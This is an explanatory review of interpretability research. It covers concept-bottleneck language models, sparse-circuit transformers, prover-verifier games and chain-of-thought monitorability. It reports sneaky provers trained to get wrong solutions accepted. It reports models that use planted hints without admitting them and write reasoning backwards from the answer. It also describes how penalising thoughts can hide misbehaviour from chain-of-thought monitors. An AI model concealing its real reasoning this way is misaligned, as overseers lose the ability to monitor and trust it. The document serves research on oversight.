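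The third explanation lists similar training passages. The software averages the model's internal vectors over the output passage, and a small, separately trained network translates the average into the format of another model's text index. A search of that index then returns the closest passages. Madsen and colleagues state that this finds similar text and doesn't estimate which training data caused the output. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), less carefully promised to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. The method can't establish that, because the model might have written the same passage without having trained on the text the search returns.

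### How much passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept module's share of a prediction as

( |k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| ) / ( |k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y| )

On held-out text, this share was 87.6% after the main training stages and 89.3% after the model was trained to follow instructions. The rest went through the residual. Guide Labs also reported that deleting the residual from the finished model changed its scores on several benchmarks only slightly, so the model doesn't seem to depend on it heavily.

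However, this share counts known and discovered concepts together. Suppose a token's score of 8 consists of 1 from known concepts, 6 from discovered ones and 1 from the residual. The concept module's share is 7/8, or 87.5%, and it would be the same if 6 came from known concepts and 1 from discovered ones. A reader could understand most of the second prediction from the concepts' names, but very little of the first. The share of Steerling-8B's predictions that passes through named concepts could therefore be anything up to 87.6%. Once the model is trained, someone can name a discovered concept by looking at what it responds to, but that name is a post-hoc explanation.

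Known concepts also reveal only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers that compute how strongly "association football" applies to a sentence are an ordinary opaque transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to explain only specified things about an output, not every neuron. They also acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could leak information about gender.

Steering gives some evidence about whether the concepts work as labelled. Adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state should make the model write more about that concept. In the model's first version, steering produced more of the target concept than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). Roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered, a problem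 they link to rarer concepts. A concept's detector and its output vector are separate sets of weights, and for these concepts the detector evidently didn't respond to the vector.

Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such pushes, and both scores improved, to 1.25 and 1.06. This training makes the model easier to control, but the improved scores are weaker evidence for the explanations than they seem, because the model learned to pass this kind of test.

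### Is the cost fixed?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical paper, describes the cost of interpretability as a fixed offset that doesn't grow with the model. The evidence comes from four families of models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. Within each pair, the models used the same training data and the same underlying design, so the opaque ones are proper baselines. For each amount of compute C, Madsen and colleagues found the model size with the lowest loss, and then fitted a curve of the form

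lowest loss = a × C^α

The exponent α measures how quickly loss falls as compute increases. Adding the concept module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. A tenfold increase in compute therefore cut loss by about 11% for diffusion models without the module and about 15% for those with it.

These slopes differ, so the gap shrank over the range Madsen and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the smallest models. The concept module has the same number of concepts at every size, and it makes up about 89% of the weights in a model with a 10-million-weight backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. Once that disadvantage is negligible, the slopes could become equal, or a different disadvantage could appear.

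The paper also describes experiments across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the range exceeds a thousandfold only if Steerling-8B itself is included. The budgets listed for the opaque models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 17-fold range, and those for the concept models run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the largest opaque budget.

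Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B's loss with a forecast from a curve fitted to smaller concept models. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse. That is close for such a large extrapolation, and it shows that concept models improve predictably. It doesn't show whether they keep pace with opaque models, because the forecast used only models with concepts. The fitted curves don't resolve this either, because their ranges for the lowest loss that diffusion models could ever reach are wide and overlap, at 1.95 to 2.84 without concepts and 0.14 to 2.47 with them.

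The concepts add relatively few weights to the model only if the list of concepts doesn't grow. Each known concept needs about 8,200 weights at Steerling-8B's width, so a million concepts would need about 8 billion, as many as the rest of the model. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. A more capable model may well need a longer list, since image classifiers leaked more when their lists were incomplete.

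#### Comparison with other models

The paper compares Steerling-8B with models from other organisations. The averages in the table cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six harder ones for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | Instruction-following version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% | 27.9% |
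| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4% | |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% | 55.4% |

The other base models average 57.8%, which is the basis for Guide Labs' statement that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of them with less compute. The company also says its model outperforms those trained with similar amounts of compute. It does outperform LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, the closest match in the table because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion weights. LLaDA leads by 10 points as a base model and by 21 after instruction training.

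These gaps don't isolate the effect of interpretability on capability, because the models learned from different data and Steerling-8B's training had unrelated faults. Late in the first stage, Guide Labs blanked out too much of the text, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. The data also contained little mathematics and code. A further 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of this and raised the average score by 10 points. An opaque model with the same data, faults and repairs would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the concept module, but the paper includes matched opaque models only in its smaller experiments.

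#### Does the model become easier to understand?

Guide Labs also claims that larger models become easier to understand. Four measures improved with compute: the concept loss, the independence loss, the concept module's share of predictions, and the rating of whether concepts promote words that fit their names. Training directly rewards improvement on the first two and pushes towards the third, so these gains mostly show that larger models are better at reducing their training losses. The fourth is more informative because no loss in these experiments targeted it, but none of the four measures tests for leakage.

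Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is especially hard to interpret. In a held-out sample, the labelling model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 labels to each passage, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reported for detecting known concepts is better evidence that the detectors work.

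Further training can also undo some of the separation. When Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions, its independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so the known and discovered concepts overlapped more in the version people would talk to.

### Sparse transformers

*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an ordinary network as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, which effectively removes those connections. Their method doesn't use a list of concepts. Training starts with a dense network and gradually reduces how many weights can be nonzero, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, and the network has to compute with those few connections.

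To explain a behaviour, the team looks for its circuit, the smallest part of the network that can produce it. They choose a simple task and remove as many units as they can while the model still performs it well. They fix each removed unit at its average value rather than zero, so it can no longer respond to the input.

One task is to close a quotation mark in computer code. Code that opens a piece of text with a double quote must close it with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit for this has 12 units and 9 connections, and works as follows:

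1. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any quotation mark. Another distinguishes double quotes from single ones.
2. When the text is due to end, an attention step looks back for the place where the first neuron was active.
3. The same step copies the second neuron's value from that place to the current position.
4. The output step turns the copied value into a matching quotation mark.

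A person can check every step of this and predict how changing one would affect the model's output. Steerling-8B's explanation could show that a concept such as "programming" contributed to the closing mark, but not how the model stored which kind of mark to use.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with about the same loss. But it also reports that, for a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to read and the model less capable. A larger sparse model can match a smaller one's capability with simpler circuits, or be more capable with equally simple circuits.

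*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that sparse training needs substantially more compute than ordinary training. The OpenAI team has so far found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many.

The method may also be harder to apply to complex tasks. Commenting on Leo Gao's (2025) announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals and principles. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Even if every connection in such a circuit were readable, a person might not be able to follow thousands of them at once.

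#### Are the circuits faithful?

A circuit that can perform a task alone may not be how the whole model performs it. The search for a circuit rewards small sets of units that get the task right, so it could find a set that succeeds only when all other units are frozen at their averages. To guard against this, the OpenAI team also checks that the model fails at the task without the circuit. This check rules out circuits the model never uses, but the units could still have a different role in the full network. "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful", a 2026 post, questions whether these circuits reflect how the full model works.

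A circuit also explains what its units do on only one task, and the same units may do something else on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up from 2026, uses an automated process built on language models to test whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data. The same work appeared under a more cautious title, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). Success on this test would be stronger evidence than a neat circuit, because an explanation that holds on all the training data can't depend on a convenient choice of task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a more modest use for these models, as a controlled testbed for interpretability methods.

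### Whether good design removes the trade-off

Barbiero and colleagues claim that the trade-off is an artefact of design, and they extend this claim to language models. They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones with no compromise on interpretability. Guide Labs makes the weaker claim that the trade-off exists but stays fixed. In contrast, OpenAI found that sparser weights made models less capable, and the survey by Gao and colleagues lists an "alignment tax" among the drawbacks of tying a model's internal features to human concepts.

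None of these experiments shows that interpretable models lose more performance as they become more capable. Guide Labs' matched models cover too small a range to rule this out, though the performance gap between them was narrowing. In OpenAI's models, the trade-off between capability and interpretability improved with size until it became difficult to keep the models readable. This could mean the performance loss rises steeply beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, or only that nobody has yet found a good way to train larger models of this kind.

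The two projects also differ greatly in how much of the model must be readable. In Steerling-8B, only the last step has to be, and a residual can carry anything the concepts miss. In principle, a model with such a residual need not lose any capability, because it could bypass its concepts and work like an ordinary transformer. Gao and colleagues describe such designs as gaining capability by letting the explanation match the computation less closely. Barbiero and colleagues' theory also pairs the ideal interpretable model with a residual model, under conditions meant to keep the two from interfering with each other.

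Equal benchmark scores can't show that a model with a residual has escaped the trade-off between interpretability and capability, because some of its accuracy may come from the residual, the part of each prediction that nobody can read. A fair comparison has to report the size of the residual alongside the accuracy. A sparse transformer has no such residual, since every nonzero weight belongs to the computation people are trying to read. Its trade-off is visible as lower capability at a given size and higher training costs.

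## Prover-verifier games: solutions trained to be checkable

Often a reader only wants to know whether a model's answer is right, not how the model computed it. A written solution can settle the question if she can follow it well enough to catch mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to write such solutions by giving it school mathematics problems and rewarding it for solutions that a much smaller model could check.

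The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. The names come from complexity theory, which studies how a weak verifier can safely accept claims from a powerful but untrusted prover. In this experiment the verifier also stands in for a person, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

### Completeness and soundness

The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues count a prover's solutions as checkable if two conditions hold:

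- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's answer is correct and the verifier scores its solution 1.
- Soundness: the verifier scores every solution with a wrong answer 0, even if a prover of the same kind wrote it to deceive.

A verifier that accepts everything fails soundness, and one that rejects everything fails completeness. The team proved that, for idealised provers with no limits on what they can write, both conditions hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its strategy first, though real networks only approximate this.

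To train for soundness, the team needed wrong solutions that look right, so they had the same prover model play two roles, changing only its instructions. Training rewards it for writing convincing, correct solutions in the helpful role and convincing but incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

"Correct" refers only to the final answer, which a program compares with the known answer. A solution with a faulty step still counts as correct if it ends in the right number.

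### One round of training

The team divided the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. Each round then went as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns from solutions to its half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. In the first round these come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
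2. The prover also starts from its original weights. For each problem it gets a random role and writes a batch of solutions, and it then learns from rewards based partly on the verifier's scores.
3. In the main runs, the team stopped when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's right ones.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round. Nothing else carries over.

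In practice the verifier gives an unbounded score V, and it learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Its loss for a pair is

−ln σ( V(right solution) − V(wrong solution) ) + λV²

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the small λ term keeps scores near zero. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the first term is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is 2.13.

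The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if its answer suits the role, and the same amount as a penalty if it doesn't. Here is an invented batch of four, with an average score of 1.5:

| Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
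| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row receives a lower reward than the incorrect but fairly convincing one in the second row. The team chose to prioritize convincingness, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

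Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that puts correctness first, giving the verifier's score to any solution whose answer suits the role and −2 to any other. Under this rule the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky role without checking any mathematics. A very small classifier could still tell the roles apart late in training under this rule, but it did little better than guessing by the last round under the main rule.

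### What people could judge

For comparison, the team trained the prover on correctness alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each question in several ways. Later, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

The team then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the correctness-only model than on those from the untrained prover, especially for problems the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful. Over successive rounds of checkability training, they judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well on those solutions as on the untrained prover's, and the model solved many more problems than it had before training.

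The model trained to produce checkable solutions still solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

Its size depends on when the comparison model stops training. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped it earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose that point. The 45-second limit also puts long solutions at a disadvantage, and someone with ten minutes might have checked them better.

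The sneaky solutions became subtler. Early ones were rambling, but a later one has a single error in an otherwise orderly calculation. In its problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate's share comes out as $100 instead of $75.

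People in a ten-person pilot got worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. This evidence is weak because the group was small and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, while practice would have made it smaller.

#### How small the verifier should be

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about useful notation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the mistakes of a similar model are easily predictable for the prover. The team did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either problem.

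They also tested soundness by training new provers only to fool a finished verifier. After the first round, none of these attacks fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack kept fooling a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. These results are good evidence that the verifiers became more robust, but they cover only the attacks tried, on one set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

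### A solver and a translator

In the OpenAI experiment, the model had to use the same text for its working and for the solution it presented. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this limited accuracy. They suggested letting one model reason without restrictions and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee trained a solver for correct answers only, froze it, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. Their version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the translator's text whenever the answer is correct; it drops the requirement that the answer be correct. Soundness stays the same. A sneaky translator supplies the wrong solutions, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it.

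A third condition ties the translator to the solver. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and training penalises it for giving any other answer. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, as solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion. These are the results on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
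| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy disappeared. The design almost guarantees this, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. It is uncertain whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this on people, though they report that the texts generally became shorter and more structured.

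The 22.3% figure is also a poor estimate of the tax. It is 35 points below the solver's accuracy, whereas the gap in the OpenAI experiment was about 20. Kim and Lee changed several parts of the original game, including the training algorithm and the verifier's loss, and stopped at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They suggest that the tax may also have a second cause, because the single prover did no reasoning before it wrote its proof, while the translator could start from a complete solution. A single model that reasoned freely before writing its proof would be a fairer comparison.

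#### A translation with a missing step

One example shows how a short translation can go wrong. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator writes that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

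The two texts therefore differ in substance only in their last number. To tell which is right, the verifier has to do the missing addition itself. That is easy here, but a translation that leaves out a hard step would be useless to a weaker reader. The translator is told to explain every step, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score.

#### When the solver is wrong

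The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to present those answers too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in the proof of their main theorem that the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to get a wrong answer accepted. This does no harm if the verifier is perfectly sound, because the attempt always fails.

In the actual training, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that a very convincing text for a wrong answer loses points. But a text with a below-average score gets −2, and with four translations in a batch, the penalty for being convincing can't exceed about 1.7. For a wrong answer, the highest reward therefore goes to a text that is slightly more convincing than average, so the reward does little to encourage translations that let a bad solution look bad. Whether readers can trust the translations depends on how often the verifier accepts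 wrong ones, which the reported accuracy figures do not measure.

### Checking an answer and explaining how it was reached

Kim and Lee use "faithful" in a much weaker sense than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Suppose the solver found the library's total by multiplying yesterday's figure by four, 4 × 42 = 168. The translator could write 42 + 126 = 168. This would correctly prove the answer and count as faithful in Kim and Lee's sense, but it would not describe the solver's method. The same would be true if the solver had reproduced the answer from its training data. The translator's instructions are to use "the exact same reasoning", but the reward does not enforce this.

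Kim and Lee thus avoid the loss of capability by explaining the solver post hoc instead of making it explainable by design. Their approach still requires more computation, since the developer must train a second model and run it on every answer. The text also no longer gives any assurance about how the solver works.

In the original game, the prover wrote its solution before the final answer, so the text could influence the answer, but the reward did not test whether it did. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability from legibility. They define explainability as giving an account of the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct, and legibility as letting a reader verify a solution, regardless of how the model reasoned. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

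That is reasonable for mathematics, where a valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless of who wrote it or why. It fails for the bank whose network refuses everyone from one postcode. A translator could write a sound argument that the applicant's debts justify a refusal under the bank's own rules, and the applicant could check every figure in it, but the network would still have refused her because of her address. A correct argument for a model's output doesn't show whether the model used a forbidden reason.

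Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a more modest goal, "verifiability without transparency". A person accepts or rejects a claim by checking details she chooses, without knowing how the model arrived at it. An organiser who checks one of a conference schedule's 20 requirements at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a conflict if one exists. If only one requirement fails, ten independent checks miss it about 60% of the time. Other tasks allow stronger checks. A standard random test catches a wrong product of two matrices at least half the time, so five independent tests all miss the error at most 1 time in 32.

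Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how often such a review accepts a false claim, if the error rate of each check is known. They also give conditions under which several small checks are reliable when one long check would be too much for the reader. Their simulations used language models as reviewers, so the error rates of human reviewers still need to be measured.

### Later training for checkable solutions

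Newer work has found that accuracy and legibility sometimes conflict and sometimes go together. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. They gave small models the first part of a correct solution and recorded how often the small models could finish it. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39).

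The pattern has clear exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and ranked eleventh for helping small models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helping them. On mathematics, small models also judged solutions more accurately when the solutions came from models that ranked high for helping them. These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that training for accuracy caused the difference. The study also had no human participants.

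*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) trained for this kind of helpfulness directly. The method cut off a model's solution at a random point, had a smaller model continue it, and rewarded the first model if the continuation reached the right answer. Accuracy was 77.0% on one set of mathematics problems and 92.0% on an easier one, compared with 76.2% and 89.4% after training on correctness alone. There was no legibility tax, though each training step needed extra computation for the smaller model.

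But this training has no sneaky role. It rewards solutions that lead a reader to the right answer and doesn't help the reader reject a wrong one, so it serves only part of the prover-verifier game's purpose. A model could also earn the reward by stating its answer early, which would help the smaller model without making the reasoning clearer.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on whole proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1, so a right answer with bad reasoning no longer earned full marks. They saw that a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low grade while listing flaws that did not exist, so they used a second model to check whether the flaws were real. The second model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. That rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the same model had supplied part of the verifier's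 reward.

The resulting prover, which also learned to assess its own proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues did not train a matched model without the verifier, so it is unknown how much capability, if any, was lost by training for checkable proofs. The loss may be small for this kind of problem, because the proof is the answer and finding a result without justifying it doesn't solve the problem.

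### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean are the extreme case of checkability. A proof in Lean is computer code, and each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe in *Lean* how a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust the proof's source. The kernel plays the role of the small verifier, but it follows exact rules instead of learned ones, so a persuasive style cannot help a sneaky prover get a wrong proof accepted.

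A proof that a machine can check may still be unreadable. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProofOptimizer* that models trained only on whether Lean accepts their proofs write correct but bloated ones. Lean does not penalize length, so this training gives models no incentive to be brief. One system's proof of the first problem from the 2025 Olympiad was 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of the ordinary written proof.

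Gu and colleagues' remedy resembles Kim and Lee's translator. A second model shortens the finished proof, and Lean rejects any version that no longer works. Unlike the translator, this model therefore can't drop a necessary step undetected. The method shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one set of problems, 57% on a harder one, and 49% on four Olympiad proofs. However, a shorter proof isn't always easier to read, since a single powerful command can replace many steps that a person would have found informative.

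Lean checks a proof only against the theorem stated in the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers still have to check which theorem the code proves.

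The gap between checking a result and explaining it is also wider in this release than it was in the school mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but only ten results came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. For nearly all the others, mathematicians can confirm that a theorem is true without learning how the model found the proof.

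DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They think a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the results but also wants people to understand them, because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could use them to solve other problems. Unlike a kernel's confirmation that a proof is valid, a readable proof might give them those ideas, even if the model found the theorem in some other way.

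## Training pressure on the chain of thought

Most recent language models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In training, developers mainly reward the answer, and the model learns to write whatever reasoning helps it earn that reward. Many people treat this text as an explanation, though nobody designed it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain showing how the model really reasoned. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

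### Planting an answer in the question

Researchers can test a chain of thought by giving the model a hint and checking whether the chain mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. The models usually chose the hinted answer, though they would often have chosen another one without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In most other cases, the chain contained an argument for the hinted answer, as if the model had worked it out without the hint.

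In one such case, the question was a trigonometry problem with the planted answer 4. The model's chain of thought gave a cosine as 0.8, which led to 4. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose 0.8.

Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. One reason to take the warning seriously is that even when a model leaves out the hint, the steps it did write may still have affected its answer. A model can also use a hint easily without writing anything down, whereas it is less able to leave out steps when it needs to write several of them to solve a problem. The 25% figure therefore measures how often one model admitted one kind of influence, and it isn't a general rate of honesty. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous,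 which is true if a doctor or a judge relies on the text.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes the causes that mattered, even if it leaves out other calculations inside the network. They divide this requirement into four criteria. Their example is a model that finds the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm by computing the third side as 13 cm and adding the three to get 30 cm.

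- Causal relevance: each step affects the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still answers 30, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning. A model that copies "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" from a false hint in the question, without mentioning the hint, fails this.
- Completeness: the chain includes every important cause of the answer.
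- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as the rules of logic.

A model that uses a planted answer without saying so violates the first three. Models also correct their own mistakes silently. For example, a chain of thought may give a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then use 13 cm to calculate the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

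Soundness doesn't fit well with the other three criteria. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they also describe all four criteria as jointly necessary. A model that actually adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 32, and writes that down, has reported its reasoning faithfully even though its arithmetic is wrong.

Few developers claim that chains of thought meet the whole list. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture. It claims only that if the text leaves something out, the model probably isn't getting the benefit of step-by-step written reasoning about it. As evidence, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. So, at least in mathematics, the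 model was using the meaning of the text and not a code hidden in the choice of words.

This weaker property is monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing or about to do. It concerns only what the model writes, so unwritten reasoning is a separate problem. An incomplete chain can still show a reader that the model is about to cheat, unless training has removed the evidence.

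### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied one of the mildest kinds of pressure. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and a simple format. Its chains of thought often mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language.

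DeepSeek reported that rewarding its model for keeping its chain of thought in one language slightly lowered performance. In an experiment on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. The company accepted this small loss because people find text in one language easier to read.

The reward depends only on which language each word is in, so a model is not penalized for admitting something unwelcome in the right language. This gives reason to expect little harm to honesty, but DeepSeek's experiment measured language and test scores, not faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged planted answers more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show the reward's effect.

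### The policy of leaving the reasoning alone

Rewarding a model based on what its chain of thought says is more dangerous. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that penalising unwanted thoughts can remove them from the text without removing the behaviour. The developer is then worse off, because the model still misbehaves but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

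Several developers have therefore adopted a policy of neither rewarding nor penalising the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by a large group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the ability to read models' reasoning a "fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, turned the idea into a recommendation for the industry in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It advises developers, all else being equal, not to train chains to "look nice", and to avoid training them for anything except better outputs and actions. It declines to recommend publishing the chains, because this would give companies a reason to tidy them up.

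The recommendation has exceptions. For example, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that process supervision, in which the developer rewards the reasoning steps as well as the result, might be worth using even if it makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* mentions researchers' worry that changes in training methods, data or scale could damage monitorability. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic states that, with some listed exceptions, it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought. It compares its monitoring to a test set in machine learning, which developers keep out of training so that the results on it are meaningful.

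#### Breaches of the policy

One of Anthropic's exceptions was an accident. A technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected tasks in on-screen computer use, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

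This was at least Anthropic's second such accident, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The earlier one affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. A more systematic test is to alter only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes.

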